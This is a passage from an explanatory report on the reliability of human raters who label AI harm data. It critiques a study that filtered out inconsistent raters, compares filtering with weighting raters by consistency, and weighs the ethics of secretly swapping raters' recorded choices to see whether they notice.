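Once a developer has measured raters' consistency, they can drop the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms and report that it flipped the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, though both figures appear to overstate the effect.

The study simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority view on whether a prompt scored above 50 for harm. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, so removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed from panels drawn from everyone on 11 prompts. The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two results.

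The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points, because the more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings.

Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts. *PluriHarms* is an unusually sensitive test because Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose prompts on which people were likely to disagree. Filtering would probably flip fewer verdicts in a dataset with clearer cases.

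The measure of inconsistency is questionable too. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than repeating items. They divided the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores varied about as much within the theme as in a random selection. But one theme can contain both mild and serious cases, so a rater who carefully distinguishes between them may get a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt about self-harm the same score.

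Filtering on this ratio would therefore favour stricter raters, and perhaps those who judge by topic. The panel could lose many of its more permissive members without a noticeable change in its demographic mix, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

Whether it is acceptable to remove raters for unstable answers depends on the raters' role. A company that wants raters to apply its harm policy can reasonably remove those who apply it inconsistently, provided it checks their answers against the policy. If the labels are supposed to represent public opinion, removing these raters also removes some of that opinion. If the raters have the authority to decide, removing some of them denies them a say because they might answer differently later.

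Giving inconsistent raters less weight is a milder alternative. *RobotEQ 3.0* uses each participant's consistency as their weight. When there are two options, someone answering at random would agree with themselves half the time, and so would keep half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. Setting the weight to 2 × agreement − 1 would correct for this chance agreement. Some weights would still be badly wrong, because consistency estimates based on a few repeats are noisy.

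Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model, and they call this an open question. A test would need to compare a model trained on the filtered labels with one trained after removing the same number of raters at random. It should also use evaluation labels from people whom the filter didn't select, because a filtered test set would favour the model trained on filtered labels.

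### Swap checks on paid raters

A developer might occasionally swap raters' choices to find out how many recording errors the raters would catch. One swap for each of 200 raters would be more informative than four for each of 50, and more like an isolated recording error. The page should have an obvious button for reporting a mistake. At the end, raters should be able to identify swaps they noticed but didn't report, as participants could in Grassi and colleagues' study. The developer must keep the original choice as the training label and shouldn't reuse swapped pairs to measure consistency, since accepting a swap can change later answers.

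Using the page means lying to someone about their own work, which is an ethical problem. The risk to each of Wu's participants was small. They consented through Prolific's standard process, received more than the site's minimum pay and read a full explanation afterwards. They could also withdraw their data, but none did.

Prolific requires researchers to explain any deception to everyone who takes part, including people who leave early, and forbids them from rejecting anyone's work because of answers the deception influenced. Researchers may invite only people who have said they are comfortable being deceived, though Prolific tells participants that they won't know in advance which studies use deception. Explaining the deception to everyone can be hard because, as *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out, people can close the page. The paper also cites advice to avoid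 deception in online research altogether.

Raters employed through a data vendor may be less free to refuse than volunteers for a one-off study, and may reasonably fear that missing a swap will count against them. At a minimum, a developer should get their general consent in advance, pay them for the time, explain the swaps soon afterwards and keep the results out of decisions about pay or future work. The results are also a poor basis for those decisions, because most people miss swaps and one miss is weak evidence that a rater was careless.

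The University of Bath allows deception in research only where it is essential and no alternative is possible. Routine swap checks to find software faults would be hard to justify under that standard, because scripted tests and honest confirmation pages can find those faults. Using swaps in a limited study of how often raters notice wrong records is easier to justify.

A developer could tell raters that some records of their choices will be wrong. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces. Each person saw eight swaps and could press a button to say that they had preferred the other face. Half the participants received no warning and missed 58% of the swaps. The other half were told to expect swaps and catch them, but still missed 24%.

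An announced check will overestimate how many errors raters catch in ordinary work, because they know to look for them. That figure may be more useful to a developer planning a confirmation page, which would also ask raters to look for errors. Vogel also found that missed swaps changed later choices in both groups. A warning removes the deception but not this effect, so raters should see their real choice again before they finish.
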